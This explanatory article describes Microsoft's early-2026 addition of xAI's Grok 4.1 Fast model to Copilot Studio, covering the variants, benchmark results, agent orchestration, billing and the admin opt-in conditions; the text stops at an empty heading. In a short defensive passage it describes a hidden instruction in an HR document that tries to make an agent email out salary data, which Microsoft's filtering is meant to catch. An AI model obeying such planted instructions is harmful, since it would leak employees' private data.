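# Grok 4.1 Fast in Microsoft Copilot Studio

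## What Microsoft announced on 19 February 2026

Grok 4.1 Fast is a language model from xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023. On 19 February 2026 Microsoft added it to Copilot Studio, its tool for business customers to build their own AI agents. The model was available as a preview to customers in the United States, and it stayed off until an organisation's administrator turned it on. It ran outside Microsoft's own systems and under xAI's contract terms. On 15 May 2026 xAI retired it from its API, the interface other companies' software uses to call its models. The main record of the announcement is a short Microsoft blog post, *More choice, more flexibility* (2026), by Ami Shastri, the product manager who leads model strategy for Copilot Studio.

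### Copilot Studio and its vocabulary

Copilot Studio is a low-code tool for building agents, which means it requires little or no programming. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses steps and calls tools to carry out a task. For example, a company's travel desk might want an agent that reads an employee's request, looks up the travel policy, queries a booking system and drafts a reply. According to Microsoft, such agents can take on long tasks as an employee would or operate autonomously, and thousands of companies use the platform.

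Microsoft calls a person who builds an agent a maker. Makers work inside a tenant, which is one organisation's separate account and data space in Microsoft's cloud, and the tenant's administrators decide which features makers can use. The February announcement offered makers a new model and left administrators to decide whether to allow it.

The announcement gave people who build agents in Copilot Studio one more choice of language model for an agent's reading, deciding and writing. It did not change Microsoft 365 Copilot, the separate assistant inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Teams.

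### xAI, Grok and the changing company names

According to Quartz, Musk founded xAI on 9 March 2023 with 11 AI researchers, several of whom had been associated with Google DeepMind. The company announced its existence that July. *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026) attributes the founding partly to Musk's dislike of OpenAI, which he had helped to found and whose ChatGPT became Grok's main rival.

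Grok is the name of both a well-known chatbot and the models behind it. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public, defines Grok as a family of frontier models, meaning models at the leading edge of the field. Developers can use those models in their own software through an API. Microsoft added one of the models to Copilot Studio, not the chatbot.

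xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in March 2025. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI with effect from 2 February 2026, so xAI was a SpaceX subsidiary when Microsoft made its announcement seventeen days later. Condon and O'Brien noted at the time that SpaceX did not disclose the terms when it announced the purchase. Quartz later described an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

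The names then changed twice in six months. On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would dissolve as a separate company and become "just" SpaceXAI, according to Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026). But the business edition of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 12 May, still listed X.AI LLC as the contracting company, and SpaceX's prospectus of 1 June still used the name xAI.

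The second change had a political origin. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that United States documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super". Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that on 4 October a user on X asked Musk about renaming the unit SpaceXSI, and Musk answered, "Yes, we will make that change". He gave no timetable, but the enterprise edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 27 October, lists SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC as the customer's counterparty. Microsoft's February post therefore uses a different name, xAI, for what is, for practical purposes, the same supplier.

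### What the blog post contained

Microsoft published Shastri's post, which is about 340 words long, at 9:30 a.m. Pacific time. Microsoft edited it on 6 March, and the edited text has no note of what changed, so any phrase in it could have been written two weeks after the announcement.

Access to Grok 4.1 Fast was much more limited than the headline's "now available" suggests. The model was in preview, Microsoft's term for a feature that customers can try before its general release, and was offered in "early access environments" (an environment is a separate workspace within a tenant). It was off by default, and an administrator had to opt in before anyone could build with it. Even then, only makers based in the United States could use it. Shastri wrote that "readiness evaluations" were under way for other regions, but named no region or date.

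Together, those conditions limited who could use the model. A maker in Chicago whose administrator had done nothing saw the same models as the day before, as did a maker in Paris regardless of what the administrator did. Shastri said explicitly that nothing changed without an opt-in and that existing agents kept running exactly as before.

Shastri described Grok 4.1 Fast as a fast-reasoning model for text, designed for large context (the amount of material a model can take in at once) and heavy use of tools. It could not generate images or other media. Copilot Studio already had models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft said that adding xAI as a third provider would let makers choose a model to suit each business task. The post has no benchmark scores or comparisons with the other available models, so makers could not tell from it which tasks Grok 4.1 Fast was supposed to be better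 at.

Shastri wrote that every model in Copilot Studio goes through security, safety and quality evaluations before rollout. A customer could reasonably have taken this to mean that Grok had performed about as well as the other models, but the post contains no evaluation results for any model. Shastri also explained that xAI's models run outside the environments Microsoft manages, and that the customer's relationship with xAI is "independent of Microsoft" and falls under xAI's own enterprise terms. Shastri added that xAI would not retain customer data or train its models on it.

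Microsoft notified administrators separately through the Message Center, where it announces changes to its cloud services. The notice, republished by PUPUWEB (2026), matches the blog post in describing Grok as an optional, text-only model for customers in the United States, offered alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft also told administrators that Grok was disabled by default because xAI is an external model provider, a reason the blog post omits. Enabling it, according to the notice, would require an opt-in for the whole tenant.

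The release began and ended on 19 February, the date of the notice, so administrators had no advance warning. That would have been a real complaint if Grok had been on by default, but it was off, so the worst result of missing the notice was that makers couldn't use it.

### Nadella's post and Musk's reply

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced the addition on X the same day. Blockchain.News' *Microsoft Copilot Studio Adds Grok 4.1 Fast* (2026) paraphrases but does not quote his post, reporting that Microsoft had added the model to Copilot Studio's line-up to give builders more choice and flexibility for custom agents. This is close to the headline of Shastri's post and adds no new facts. Nadella's post stands out because it came from the chief executive, and few of Microsoft's many small changes to Copilot Studio need him to announce them.

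Musk replied briefly on the network his own company owns, hinting that the next version was coming soon rather than discussing the product Nadella was promoting. Mahavadi's *Elon Musk Teases Grok 4.2 After Microsoft Update* calls that version 4.2, though xAI styles it Grok 4.20, and notes that Musk gave no date or details of its features. This was an odd message for business customers on the first day of a preview, because a company that builds an agent has to test it against a particular model, and the head of the supplier was saying within hours or so that a newer one was on its way. The exchange did not commit Microsoft to offering that successor in Copilot Studio.

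### The summit in New Delhi

The evidence suggests that the Grok announcement was separate from the India AI Impact Summit, although Microsoft had a large presence at the summit, a gathering of governments and AI companies that ran in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February.

Microsoft described its business at the summit in *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide*, a long post by its president, Brad Smith, and its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton. They reported that Microsoft was on pace to invest $50 billion by the end of the decade in bringing AI to the Global South. They covered data centres, training for two million Indian teachers, data for African languages and a food security project starting in Kenya. They did not mention Grok, xAI or Copilot Studio.

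The people do not fit either. Smith was the Microsoft executive who spoke at the summit (Business Today, 2026), and NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* picked him out among the technology executives there. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the chief executives of Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic among those attending, but not Nadella. A list of famous guests is weak evidence about who was missing. But Nadella had toured India only two months earlier, when Microsoft announced a $17.5 billion investment in the country, according to its *Satya Nadella’s India Visit* (2025), and none of these accounts mentions him attending or speaking in February. Gusain (2026), in *Apple, Perplexity, xAI*, counted both Musk and xAI among the summit's conspicuous absentees.

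Microsoft made the announcement in a blog post, an administrators' notice and a message on X. Shastri's post went up at eleven at night New Delhi time, and the product was closed to makers in India, so it would have been a strange thing to unveil to an Indian audience. The shared week looks like a coincidence.

### What "partnership" meant here

Shastri writes that xAI "joins" a "growing model provider lineup", and does not use the word "partnership". That description is fair: Microsoft added another company's model to those available in Copilot Studio and gave administrators a way to exclude it.

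Neither the post nor the press reports of the exchange between Nadella and Musk mention any payment between the companies, investment by one in the other, or commitment to buy a minimum amount of computing or model use. Some commercial agreement presumably existed, since somebody has to pay for running the model, but these documents do not include its terms. The arrangement was evidently not exclusive, since Microsoft was offering Grok beside two of its direct competitors and xAI was free to sell the same model to developers through its own API.

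The two companies were already doing business before the announcement, which did not mark a reconciliation between them. Grok had come to Microsoft's data centres in May 2025, when Musk made a friendly video appearance at Microsoft's developer conference while suing the company, as Fortune (2025) reported. He had sued Microsoft and OpenAI the year before over his early contributions to OpenAI.

The rivalry continued in 2026. Mississippi officials said in January that xAI would spend $20 billion on a data centre called MACROHARDRR, a name that Condon and O'Brien interpreted as a likely pun on Microsoft's. In its June prospectus, SpaceX described Macrohard as a platform in development, meant to emulate digital workflows, help people operate computers and create a software company run entirely by AI. Microsoft was thus selling its customers access to a model from a company that planned, at least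 on paper, to automate software businesses like Microsoft's.

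## The model: what Grok 4.1 Fast can do and which version Microsoft offered

xAI released Grok 4.1 Fast to developers on 19 November 2025, two days after putting its parent model, Grok 4.1, into the consumer apps. Microsoft added Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio exactly three months later. xAI's launch post, *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), calls it the company's best model for tool calling, built for business work such as customer support and finance. xAI released two variants, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. Microsoft's announcement did not make clear which variant its customers were getting.

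### Two variants at one price

A reasoning model writes out intermediate working before it answers. It may split a request into steps, try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and its final reply draws on all of that text. The working takes time and uses tokens, the pieces of text (often parts of words) that models read and write and that providers charge for. A non-reasoning model starts its answer at once. xAI recommended grok-4-1-fast-reasoning for "maximal intelligence" and grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning for "instant responses".

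The reasoning and non-reasoning versions may be a single network. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, has one entry for Grok 4.1 Fast in its *xAI* listing and lets developers turn reasoning on or off with a parameter. Willison reported in *Grok 4 Fast* that both modes of the predecessor used the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. xAI's launch post does not confirm this for the newer model. The distinction matters little in practice, because a customer who cannot turn reasoning on gets non-reasoning results, however good the network is with reasoning on.

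Both variants cost $0.20 per million input tokens, the text a model reads, and $0.50 per million output tokens, the text it writes. If an agent reads 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents and writes a 500-token reply, a thousand such requests would cost $2.25. At the prices VentureBeat (2025) listed, they would cost $17.50 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and $37.50 with xAI's larger Grok 4. The reasoning variant would cost more than $2.25 because it writes more tokens for the same answer.

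Those were xAI's prices for developers using its API. Microsoft bills the use of a published Copilot Studio agent at its "established rates", even when it runs on an experimental model, so a maker could not assume that xAI's low token price would reduce their bill.

### How a model calls a tool

A language model only produces text. With tool calling, some of that text triggers actions in other software. xAI's launch post gives the example of a hotel support agent with four tools, one each for finding a guest by email address, fetching a booking's details, looking for available rooms and changing a booking.

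A guest asks to move to an Executive Suite. The model first writes a short structured request with the name of the first tool and the guest's email address. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, perhaps a guest number and the current reservation. The model reads the result, requests a search for available suites, reads that result, and requests the change to the booking. It tells the guest that the upgrade is done only after these steps.

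The model can make a mistake at any of those steps. It can pick the wrong tool, put the wrong date in a request, or change the booking before checking that a suite is free. Because an agent acts on the booking itself, its mistakes can leave a guest without a room, while a chatbot's would only produce a wrong answer.

xAI trained Grok 4.1 Fast for this work with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour succeeded. The practice took place in simulated environments with tools from dozens of domains. xAI also put particular weight on long conversations with many turns, because models tend to get worse as the material in front of them grows.

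### xAI's launch results

The headline result came from τ²-bench Telecom, a simulated customer support desk. Barres and Dong (2025) designed it to fix a weakness in earlier tests, where only the agent could use tools and the customer just supplied information. Here the simulated customer has tools too, so the agent might have to talk the customer through changing a setting on a phone that the agent cannot touch. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres and Dong found that models did markedly worse when they had to guide a user this way.

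According to VentureBeat, Grok 4.1 Fast scored higher than every other model in xAI's comparison, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The 100% and $105 beside xAI's chart could easily be the ends of its axes. Artificial Analysis, the independent testing company that xAI credits with verifying the result, measured a more reliable 93.3% for the reasoning variant, according to Dataconomy's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning)*.

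xAI's second test was version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. *Gorilla*, the Berkeley project behind it, added web searches that take several steps, the management of an agent's memory, and a check on whether results change with the format of the prompt. LLM Reference's *BFCL* gives the weights in the overall score: 40% for those agentic tasks, 30% for conversations of several turns, and 10% each for two sets of simpler calls and for recognising when no available function fits. VentureBeat reported 72% for the reasoning variant. That number also sits beside a chart in xAI's post, so it is less certain than it looks.

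xAI reported that Grok 4.1 Fast had half the hallucination rate of Grok 4 Fast, the previous model in the line. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. xAI also reported that the model performed on a par with the larger Grok 4 on FActScore, a method that splits a piece of writing into individual claims and checks each one. In the post, xAI did not specify which variant achieved either result. Customers also can't tell from the halving how often the model is wrong, since the rate could have fallen from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. In its product listing *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning*, Microsoft later credited xAI with a roughly threefold improvement over earlier fast models, but did not explain why the figure had grown.

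xAI also published three search results, all for the model working with its new Agent Tools API, a set of tools for searching the web and X, reading files and running code on xAI's servers. Grok led clearly on Research-Eval, with 63.9 against 55.9 for Gemini 3 Pro. It led by far more on X Browse, a test of searching X that xAI wrote itself. VentureBeat credited it with the highest score on all three, but this is wrong: on FRAMES, Gemini 3 Pro had 90.9 to Grok's 87.6. These results are the least useful to a Copilot Studio customer, because Microsoft's announcement does not mention xAI's search tools.

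### What independent testers measured

Artificial Analysis ran the same tests on both variants. The table shows eight of the ten scores, as republished on LLMBase's pages *Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning)* and *Grok 4.1 Fast (Non-reasoning)*.

| Test | What it measures | Reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Customer support with tools | 93.3% | 63.7% |
| Long-context reasoning | Questions about long documents | 68.0% | 22.0% |
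| IFBench | Following precise instructions | 52.7% | 36.5% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | Tasks on a computer's command line | 24.2% | 14.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 82.2% | 39.9% |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 89.3% | 34.3% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 85.3% | 63.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge across many subjects | 85.4% | 74.3% |

The non-reasoning variant scores lower than the reasoning variant on every benchmark listed. The gap is proportionally smallest on MMLU-Pro, where a model can often answer by recalling facts from its training, and reaches 55 points in mathematics, where the answer has to be worked out. The τ²-bench gap matters most for anyone building an agent. On that test, which xAI put at the top of its announcement, the reasoning variant failed about one task in fifteen and the non-reasoning variant failed more than one in three.

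Artificial Analysis also combines its tests into an overall index. The reasoning variant had 38.6 in Dataconomy's copy of April 2026 and the non-reasoning variant 23.6 in LLMBase's. (LLMBase's 30.6 for the reasoning variant comes from a later version of the index with harder tests, which makes the gap look smaller than it was.)

Vals AI's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Reasoning)* (2025) also found at launch that the reasoning variant consistently beat the non-reasoning one. The reasoning variant placed third on a corporate finance test. Vals AI wrote that the non-reasoning variant "struggles", and its best rank was tenth, in a programming contest. Both performed about as well as their predecessors, which makes the release look like a smaller improvement than it did in xAI's charts. By March 2026, the non-reasoning variant ranked 23rd of 36 models on a test of financial agents and 60th of 63 on one about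 mortgage taxes, according to Vals AI's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*.

Grok 4.1 Fast is no longer xAI's latest model. Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models* lists four later releases, Grok 4.20, 4.3, 4.6 and 4.7. But the gap between the reasoning and non-reasoning modes has persisted. According to Dataconomy's *Grok 4.3 (Non-reasoning)*, Grok 4.3 without reasoning scored 65.8% on τ²-bench in May 2026, only two points higher than its predecessor in the same mode.

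### "Fast-reasoning" or non-reasoning

Microsoft's February announcement used the label "fast-reasoning", but its Copilot Studio documentation lists only one Grok model, "Grok 4.1 Fast (Non-reasoning)". Microsoft tags this model General, a category for everyday chat with the lowest cost and delay and "shallow-to-moderate" reasoning depth. The suggested uses are drafting, summarising, translating, answering common questions and automating simple actions. Complex analysis and troubleshooting across several systems fall under a different category, Deep, which included reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic but no Grok model.

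The announcement used the phrase "fast-reasoning", but Microsoft did not offer grok-4-1-fast-reasoning, the variant xAI was selling under that name. A developer who searched for the phrase would have found the wrong variant. The phrase could just mean that the model is quick, since any language model does some reasoning in the ordinary sense of the word.

Microsoft knew the difference between the two variants. Eight days after the announcement, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives* (Moneypenny, 2026) introduced both to Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service through which developers rent AI models. Moneypenny recommended the reasoning variant for multi-step decisions and complex inputs, and the non-reasoning variant for summarising, classifying and other high-volume work where speed matters more than depth. Microsoft kept the term "fast-reasoning" when it edited the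 Copilot Studio post on 6 March.

Carelessness seems more likely than an attempt to mislead. The Foundry listing for the reasoning variant says to "enable the reasoning variant" for deeper analysis, and that the model may handle complex problems less well than the reasoning variant. Somebody evidently reused text written for the other model by mistake. Microsoft also revises its Copilot Studio documentation as it adds and removes models, so the current list does not prove what the menu showed on 19 February. Still, neither the announcement nor the documentation lists a reasoning variant of Grok as available in Copilot Studio.

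Microsoft's post gave no scores, so the obvious place for a maker to look was xAI's launch post, which reported first place on τ²-bench. A maker who relied on that result would have expected an agent to complete more than nine in ten support tasks, but the available variant completed fewer than two in three under the same test conditions. Microsoft's Foundry listing for that variant, *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning*, says it "retains frontier-level tool-calling performance", which is hard to reconcile with a drop of 30 points.

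For the travel desk agent described earlier, the non-reasoning variant could probably sort incoming requests, summarise the travel policy and draft replies well enough, and employees would wait less for an answer. It would be a riskier choice for rebooking a three-city trip when one flight breaks the policy and another has sold out, because the agent has to keep track of several constraints and choose its tool calls in the right order. None of the published tests ran inside Copilot Studio, where Microsoft's instructions and the maker's own tools also affect the outcome, so the gap between the variants could be larger or smaller on a given agent. The maker would have to test the agent on its own tasks to find out.

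The two variants differ in more than capability. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) tested each variant twenty times with the same pseudo-scientific claim, and the average credibility rating was about 75 without reasoning and about 50 with it. Reports of any test result, including safety results, therefore need to name the variant.

### How much text the model could take in

The "large context" in Microsoft's announcement refers to the model's context window, which has to hold the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the results of tool calls. xAI gave both variants a window of two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million English words, and advertised it as one of the model's main selling points.

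Microsoft does not state how much of that window Copilot Studio made available. The announcement gives no figure, and the documentation lists no context window for Grok or any other model on the menu, so makers could not count on two million tokens.

In Foundry, Microsoft lists a context window of 128,000 tokens for each variant, about a sixteenth of xAI's figure, though the text of the reasoning listing also advertises the full two million. This is a reason not to assume that Copilot Studio offered the full window, but it doesn't settle the question, because Grok ran there on xAI's systems and not in Foundry. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast (Non-Reasoning)* gives different rates for requests above 128,000 tokens, so the launch price did not cover the longest requests.

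Even the full window would have been of limited use without reasoning. xAI said its training kept performance consistent across all two million tokens, but the non-reasoning variant answered 22% of Artificial Analysis's questions about long documents correctly. A maker could perhaps have loaded an archive of contracts into the agent, but would have been unwise to rely on it to compare them.

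## How an agent uses the model and who can switch it on

When a maker picked Grok 4.1 Fast for an agent, the model worked out how to handle each request and wrote the reply. Microsoft's software handled most of the steps in between. Microsoft calls this generative orchestration, because the model decides which knowledge, tools and topics to use. Before a maker could pick Grok, the organisation had to meet seven conditions, some of which are easy to confuse.

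### One request to an HR agent

Microsoft used an HR onboarding agent as its example when it added Anthropic's models to Copilot Studio in September 2025. The maker links the agent to HR documents, FAQs and policies, sets up its conversation flows and chooses a primary model. Suppose the maker has also added a tool named Order Laptop, and a new employee asks when their health insurance starts and whether they can have a laptop by Monday.

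Copilot Studio gives the model the employee's message, the maker's instructions, and the name, description, inputs and outputs of each tool and topic the agent can use. A topic is a conversation path that the maker defines in advance, such as the steps for resetting a password. According to Microsoft, the system also refers to the last ten turns of the conversation, so the employee can later write "make it a Mac" without explaining what "it" is.

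The model then writes a plan, an ordered list of steps. Here the plan might be to search the HR documents for the insurance rules and then call Order Laptop. The model chooses these steps largely by matching the request to names and descriptions. Microsoft warns makers that the model is less likely to choose a tool with a name like "Flow1" than one whose name describes its job, so poor labels can lead to poor results even with a good model.

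If the laptop tool needs a delivery address that the employee hasn't given, the model writes a question asking for it, using the name and description of the missing input. In older Copilot Studio agents, the maker had to add such questions by hand. Microsoft's software can check the employee's answer against a list of accepted values or a formula before the plan continues.

Microsoft's software carries out the plan. It searches the HR documents, which the agent can read but not change, and returns the relevant passages, often with citations. It then sends the delivery address to the laptop tool, and the company's ordering system places the order.

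The model can still choose the wrong tool or inputs, so Microsoft tells makers not to leave every decision to it. A maker can require the employee to confirm an order first, or send expensive orders to a manager for approval. For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to reverse, Microsoft recommends fixed rules that the model cannot reinterpret. That advice would have mattered more than usual with Grok because the non-reasoning variant had weak results on support tasks.

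Once the results are back, the model combines them into one reply with the insurance date and the laptop order. The maker can add a last step that edits or replaces the reply before the employee sees it, for example to remove a private phone number.

Microsoft's software also checks the employee's message, the retrieved documents and the tools' results for malicious or harmful instructions. If an HR document contains a hidden instruction to email out salary data, for example, the software is supposed to catch it. When it detects an attack, it stops the agent and records an error on the activity map, a diagram of the steps the agent took. A maker can also use the map to compare models by sending the same request to an agent with Grok and then with GPT-4.1 and seeing where the two plans differ.

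An agent with Grok as its primary model could still use other models for some language tasks. A maker can add a custom prompt as a tool, and each prompt has its own model setting, which defaults to GPT-4.1 mini. In the onboarding example, Microsoft suggested one model for employees' everyday questions and another for compliance checks and interpreting policy. Splitting the work this way would have been sensible with Grok, given how badly the non-reasoning variant did on questions about long documents.

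An agent can also start without a message from anyone. For example, adding a new employee's record to a database could trigger the HR agent to plan and carry out the first onboarding tasks. Agents that start this way, and the tools they call, use the maker's credentials. If the maker can open every personnel file, an agent following a bad plan could open those files too, and no employee would be in the conversation to notice.

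### The model menu

A maker changes the primary model using a menu on the agent's Overview page. Microsoft gives each model a tag for the kind of work it suits and another for how finished it is.

Microsoft tags models as General for everyday work, Deep for complex problems, or Auto if they adjust the amount of reasoning at each turn. Deep models are the slowest and most expensive. Auto suits a helpdesk that gets a mix of easy and hard requests. In the June 2026 list, Grok, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were General, GPT-5 Reasoning and Claude Opus 4.6 were Deep, and GPT-5 Auto was the only Auto model.

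An HR agent could reasonably use any of the three. A General model should be able to look up when insurance starts. A Deep model is suited to working out the parental leave of someone who has just moved between two subsidiaries with separate policies.

Whether a company can rely on the agent depends more on the release type. The examples below come from the same list and are for US customers.

| Release type | What it means | Example |
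|---|---|---|
| Experimental | For testing, with possible slowdowns, timeouts and gaps in availability | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Preview | Also for testing, but may later become generally available | GPT-5 Reasoning |
| Generally available | Ready for production use | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Default | The model every agent starts with, and the fallback when another is unavailable | GPT-4.1 |
| Retired | A former default, usable for up to a month longer | GPT-4o |

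Microsoft's blog post announced Grok as a preview, but its documentation tagged the model experimental. The difference is small, but Microsoft describes preview models as possible future products and doesn't describe experimental ones that way. A company that built an HR agent on Grok expecting a general release was relying on the blog post's looser use of "preview".

Microsoft advised against using Grok in production, partly because of its safety results, but makers could still publish an agent that ran on an experimental model.

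### What a request costs

Microsoft charges for agents in Copilot credits, based on what the agent does rather than how many tokens the model reads and writes. In its July licensing guide, Microsoft (2026) sets the pay-as-you-go price at one cent per credit. A company can instead buy packs of 25,000 credits for $200 a month, or 0.8 cents each, but unused credits expire at the end of the month. Companies that pay for a year in advance get discounts of 5% to 20%.

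Under the rates Microsoft published in March 2026, an answer the maker wrote in advance costs 1 credit, an answer the model generates costs 2, and an agent action such as calling a tool costs 5. Searching the whole organisation's data through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects a company's emails, files and other records, costs 10.

At those rates, the new employee's request would cost 12 credits, or 12 cents: 5 for searching the HR documents, 5 for ordering the laptop and 2 for the reply. It might cost only 7, because Microsoft is not entirely consistent about charging for knowledge searches. Its rules charge 5 credits for each search, but its worked example of an order-processing agent includes no charge for looking up product details, only for the agent's four other actions.

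Either figure is far more than the model itself would have cost at xAI's token prices, which is about a cent even for a request that needed several calls. But Microsoft charges the same basic rates whichever model the agent uses, so Grok's low token price did not make it cheaper for the customer than GPT-4.1.

Like any other non-reasoning model on the menu, Grok avoided the surcharge for reasoning models, which is 100 credits for every ten responses. With GPT-5 Reasoning, the employee's request would cost at least 10 credits more, roughly doubling the bill.

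Many companies would have paid nothing extra for the HR agent. Within fair-use limits, Microsoft does not charge for an employee's use of an internal agent if the employee has a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence ($30 a month) and the agent runs under that employee's identity. Makers could also try Grok for free in Copilot Studio's built-in test chat, where messages do not count towards billed use, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Copilot Studio billing and licensing*.

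A busy agent can use up a company's prepaid credits. Microsoft disables the company's custom agents when usage reaches 125% of the prepaid amount. Conversations already under way can finish, but the next employee to open the agent gets a message that it has reached its usage limit. A company can avoid this by adding pay-as-you-go billing.

### The seven conditions for using Grok

Microsoft told administrators that the customer needed a US tenant, while the February announcement limited the model to makers based in the United States. The two versions leave it unclear whether a US company's maker in Toronto could use Grok. US government agencies on Microsoft's separate government clouds could not use it, since GPT-4o was the only model Microsoft listed for those clouds.

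The maker also needed an early access environment, a workspace that gets Microsoft's updates before others do. An administrator creates one by choosing "Get new features early" during setup, according to Microsoft's *Early release cycle environments*, and only some regions have that option. To move an existing HR agent to early access, the administrator had to create a new early access environment and copy the agent's old environment into it.

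Microsoft deliberately prevents administrators from converting an early access environment into a standard one. To go back, they have to copy everything into a new standard environment, wait 24 hours and delete the early access one. The safest way to try Grok was therefore to copy the HR agent's environment and leave the original running.

Next, an administrator had to allow xAI as a provider in the Microsoft 365 admin center, the website where an organisation manages its Microsoft accounts and services. The steps were probably the same as those in Microsoft's *Connect to Mistral's AI models*, since Mistral also supplies its model from outside Microsoft's systems and under its own terms. In that guide, a global administrator, who has the most powerful role in the tenant, opens the Copilot settings, chooses "AI providers for other large language models", agrees to the provider's terms and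 selects "Allow provider". The change can take a few hours to take effect.

Microsoft gave almost identical steps for turning on Anthropic's models until January 2026, when Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, an outside company that handles customer data under Microsoft's contract and oversight. Microsoft then moved Anthropic to a separate menu and turned its models on by default for most commercial customers outside the UK, the EU and its close trading partners. A typical American company therefore had Claude on by default but had to turn Grok on.

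The external models setting is in the Power Platform admin center, where administrators manage makers' environments. They can turn on xAI's models for one environment or a group of them, but only after someone has allowed xAI in the Microsoft 365 admin center.

Microsoft's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio for US customers* (2026), the notice of 19 February, tells administrators to opt in through "one of the following admin centers", but the documentation requires both. An administrator who followed the notice and went straight to the Power Platform admin center would have been unable to tick the box there.

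Because Grok was experimental, using it required turning on preview and experimental models as well as external models. Microsoft introduced the separate setting for preview and experimental models in the Power Platform admin center on 29 August 2025, replacing an older preview setting. Administrators can also control this setting for a whole group of environments. Doing so locks it in each environment, so a local administrator who wants to try Grok has to ask whoever manages the group.

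The environment also needed the "Move data across regions" setting, which Microsoft requires for all experimental models. Microsoft's documentation makes no exception for American customers or for Grok, so an administrator who had turned data movement off would have had to turn it on. The requirement seems odd for a model available only in the United States, because the setting exists for customers in regions where Microsoft does not host the AI service, and Microsoft's *Turn on copilots and generative AI features* lists the US among the regions where it hosts OpenAI's models.

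The last condition was that makers review and accept xAI's terms, which Microsoft said applied in place of its own. This may have been the weakest of the seven checks. An HR employee trying to finish an onboarding agent is not the best person to assess a supplier's contract, and will probably click "accept" if the company's administrators have already allowed the model.

Together, the conditions made it very hard to turn on Grok by accident. They were also stricter than those for Mistral Medium 3.5, which joined the menu in late May 2026. Mistral's model was also experimental and ran outside Microsoft's systems, but Microsoft offered it in every region on its public list and did not limit it to early access environments. Outside hosting therefore doesn't explain why Microsoft restricted Grok by region and to early access environments.

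### What a maker saw

The two settings in the Power Platform admin center are easy to confuse. "External" refers to who supplies the model, and "preview and experimental" refers to how finished it is. Grok was both external and experimental. Suppose an American company had already allowed Anthropic and xAI as providers and turned on data movement. Going by the June list, the maker of its HR agent would have had these choices.

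| Settings and environment | Could choose, for example | Could not choose |
|---|---|---|
| External models off, experimental models on, early access environment | GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Reasoning | Any Claude model, Grok |
| External models on, experimental models off, early access environment | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5 Reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok |
| Both on, standard environment | GPT-5 Reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 | Grok |

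The middle row is the most confusing in practice. The administrator has turned on external models, and the maker can use Claude, which is external, but not Grok. Grok also requires the experimental setting, which is off. Tobias Asböck, an engineer who writes about Microsoft 365, describes the same requirement for Mistral's model in Topedia's *Mistral AI as an external LLM provider in Copilot Studio (Preview)* (2026).

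If makers can see external models in the menu but can't select them, an administrator may have removed their access. If other external models work but the one they want is missing, an administrator may still need to allow its provider in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft offers both only as possible explanations, and neither would have helped a maker whose environment was the wrong type.

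With both settings on and an early access environment, the maker could choose Grok under the xAI heading and accept the terms.

### Limiting Grok to certain people

At first, administrators could allow xAI in the Microsoft 365 admin center only for the whole tenant. On 27 March 2026, Microsoft (2026) told them that they would be able to limit a provider to particular users or groups, with release planned for late April. For each provider, an administrator can list up to 999 users and groups in any combination. Groups can contain other groups, so this limit is unlikely to restrict even a very large company.

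The new control replaced a simple on/off switch. Topedia's *Granular access control for third-party AI model providers in Microsoft 365 Copilot* explains that, for Anthropic, "on" became "All users" and "off" became "No users", so nobody gained or lost access in the changeover. Administrators who wanted narrower access had to set it up. Changes can take several hours, and Topedia warns against relying on the 15 minutes shown on the screen.

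The control applies to a whole provider, so an administrator could not use it to let the HR team use one of Anthropic's models and block another. This made no difference for xAI, because Copilot Studio had only one Grok model.

More seriously, the limit can affect the people who use an agent as well as those who build it. Microsoft warns that an agent that needs a particular provider may behave differently for someone without access to that provider. If a company had limited xAI to its five makers and one of them had published the HR agent, a new employee outside that group might have had a different experience from the one the maker had tested. Microsoft does not say whether the agent would switch models for that person or stop working. It was sensible to test the agent with an account outside the group before giving it to anyone else.

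Even if Microsoft finished releasing the control on schedule, customers had only two or three weeks to use it with Grok before xAI retired the model on 15 May. For most of the time Grok was available, a company that wanted to limit it to a few people had to do so by restricting who could build agents in the early access environment.

### When an administrator withdraws access

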